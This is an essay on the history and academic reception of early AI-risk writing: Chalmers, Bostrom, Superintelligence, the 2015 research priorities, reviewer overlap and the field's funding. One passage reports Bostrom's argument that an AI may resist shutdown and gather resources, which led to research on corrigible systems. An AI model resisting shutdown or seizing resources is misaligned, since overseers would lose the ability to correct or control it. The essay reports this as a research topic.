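Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose an AI does all the work on itself, so that the effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, its intelligence grows by a constant amount each year. These definitions make it easier to see what Chalmers's proportionality thesis leaves out, but Bostrom still had to judge how recalcitrance would behave with little evidence.

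Burden and colleagues treat the book as the culmination of this period because it gathered the existing ideas and brought them to a wider audience. Gates and Musk praised it. Burden and colleagues suggest that the publicity may have helped to increase research and funding, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Later researchers could cite one book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in place of several papers. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) cite only that book in the abstract of *AGI Safety Literature Review* when they say that AGI raises serious safety problems. This makes the papers' influence harder to measure, because a citation of the book may refer to ideas from Bostrom's 2012 paper or to ideas that first appeared in the book.

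### The research priorities of 2015

In January 2015 AI researchers and others met at the conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The attendees helped draft a list of research topics to accompany an open letter, which eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out these topics, which had also appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. Dewey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, led the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies.

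About half of the text covers near-term questions such as unemployment, autonomous weapons and who should pay when a self-driving car kills somebody. Russell and colleagues then group the technical work under four headings. Verification means checking that engineers built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security means protecting the system from attackers, and control concerns whether people can fix it after it starts running.

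Bostrom's 2012 paper most clearly influenced the section on long-term control, where Russell and colleagues cited it for the points that an AI may resist shutdown and gather resources. They wanted research on when this would happen and on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist being turned off or changed. This was a useful step beyond the paper because it turned a prediction about hypothetical agents into problems that researchers could work on.

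The reference list gives a rough idea of how much the early publications contributed. Of its 85 entries, three are from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and *Minds and Machines*: Chalmers's article, Yampolskiy's commentary and Bostrom's paper. Two more are from the 2012 AGI conference in Oxford. Six are technical reports that MIRI published itself in 2014. Russell and colleagues referred to *Superintelligence* six times in the text, Bostrom's paper three times and Chalmers once. For Omohundro's argument they cited his 2007 talk at the Singularity Summit, although his conference paper had been in print for seven years. They didn't cite Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter, or even Dewey's own 2011 paper on learning values.

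People could sign the letter without believing in an intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues quoted the American AI association's 2008–09 panel's sceptical view, and described their work as a natural continuation of that panel and similar projects. They argued that modest research was justified as long as the chance of very capable AI was not negligible, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. The signatures therefore strongly suggest that research on safe AI had become respectable, but they are weak evidence that AI researchers accepted Chalmers's or Bostrom's arguments.

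### How independent was the vetting?

Some of the same people wrote, edited and commented on several of these works.

| Person | Earlier role | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Yudkowsky's chapter | Served on the programme committee of Müller's conference, where he was an invited speaker |
| Goertzel | Commented on Yudkowsky's draft | Edited AGI proceedings, advised the guest editor of the Chalmers commentaries and wrote one of them |
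| Hutter | Commented on Chalmers's draft | Wrote a commentary, helped edit AGI proceedings and co-wrote the 2018 literature review |
| Muehlhauser | Commented on Bostrom's 2012 paper | Co-wrote two Springer chapters and a draft of the survey, and gave feedback on the 2015 priorities |
| Steinhart | Wrote a commentary on Chalmers | Co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses* |
| Sotala | Co-wrote the survey | Commented on the 2018 literature review |

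Critics can argue that a few sympathetic venues lent academic standing to a small network. Bostrom co-edited the Oxford University Press volume that included Yudkowsky's work. An invitation from the Singularity Institute led Chalmers to develop his argument, and the six people he thanks for comments include Shulman and Michael Vassar, then the institute's president. Müller invited Bostrom to speak and then published the paper. A journal invited a MIRI researcher and a commentator on Chalmers to write the survey. Later authors could cite each publication as a respectable source, so a reader might mistake the work of one group, whose members had talked to one another for years, for half a dozen separate academic sources.

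On this reading, the problem is more that the people deciding what to print had already accepted that the subject deserved attention than that anyone broke the rules. An editor who thought the idea foolish would have asked for much more evidence. The commentators neglected Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which supports this criticism. Muehlhauser and Helm's claim also changed when it reached the survey, which looks like what happens when authors cite work they already find convincing.

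Defenders can reply that the venues printed many opposing views. Chalmers counted ten of the commentaries on his article as sceptical, and the Springer volume has six sceptical chapters as well as the signed responses. Three anonymous referees read Bostrom's paper. Chalmers thanks the sceptics McDermott and Hofstadter for comments on his drafts, and Yudkowsky thanks Hibbard, whose proposal he attacks, for comments on his.

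Defenders can also point out that authors and reviewers overlap in every new field, because few other people know the subject. Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind and didn't need the Singularity Institute's approval. Russell and Norvig had discussed Good's intelligence explosion before Yudkowsky's chapter came out, and had no need to please a small charity. Publication also opened the arguments to critics. Müller, who published Bostrom's paper, later co-wrote the best-known attack on how people use it. Thorstad could examine Chalmers's premises one by one because Chalmers had written them down.

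The venues did print critics' objections, as their defenders say, but only Chalmers had to reply publicly to a large group of critics. Shulman and Bostrom, two of the people closest to the institute, wrote the commentary that most changed his argument, which counts against the idea that insiders were always lenient with one another. It also suggests that the outside sceptics often didn't know the arguments well enough to find the important faults, though they had the most reason to look for them.

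### A research culture outside the journals

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It did not grow into an ordinary academic field centred on journals. Ahmed and colleagues begin by imagining a computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models, and later reads research papers on the forums. They argue that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating its members' claims, which is fair, although a claim's origin can't settle whether it is true.

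According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's online writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. The AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe". If he is right, the journal articles and the Oxford volume had not made the subject respectable to most academics.

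Researchers' reasons for avoiding journals also resemble the ones Muehlhauser gave in 2011. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers do need to work quickly, but speed doesn't make a mistaken result more useful. Transformer also reports that language researchers complain about newcomers who rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. According to a disclosure in the article, its publisher depends mainly on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders.

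For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about the ethics of AI, which concentrates on present harms such as bias, and 609 as mixed. So safety researchers do publish in refereed venues, at least if "safety" includes everything their keywords pick up. But 83.1 per cent of the collaborations were between authors in the same group.

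They trace the safety camp back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the figures don't justify blaming the early network for this separation. Ethics researchers also worked mostly with one another, with 68.2 per cent of their collaborations staying within their group, compared with 73.5 per cent for safety researchers. The data also start in 2020, long after the early papers, and cover co-authorship rather than peer review.

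### Separating the papers from everything else

The clearest effects of the early publications are the textbook citations and the survey. Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro in the third edition of their textbook, which came out before the deep learning boom and five years before *Superintelligence*, so neither can explain the citations. Sotala and Yampolskiy also wrote their survey before *Superintelligence*, and would have had much less academic work to organise without the early papers. The papers also gave Bostrom tested material for *Superintelligence*, though he had been writing about the subject since 1998 and might well have written the book anyway.

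The growth of the field after 2014 is much harder to credit to the papers. Deep learning began to transform AI in 2012, when faster hardware let engineers train much larger neural networks. Burden and colleagues list the successes that followed in image recognition, Atari games, Go and protein folding. These successes didn't depend on the publications about catastrophe, but they made very capable AI easier to take seriously. Russell and colleagues open their 2015 research priorities with recent progress in speech recognition, translation and self-driving cars, and argue that commercial rewards were drawing in more investment. Both would have given them reason to act even if Chalmers and Bostrom had never published.

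Musk recommended *Superintelligence* to millions of followers in 2014 and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in January 2015. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on what it calls navigating transformative AI. Karnofsky, who co-founded it under its earlier name, was the analyst who declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012.
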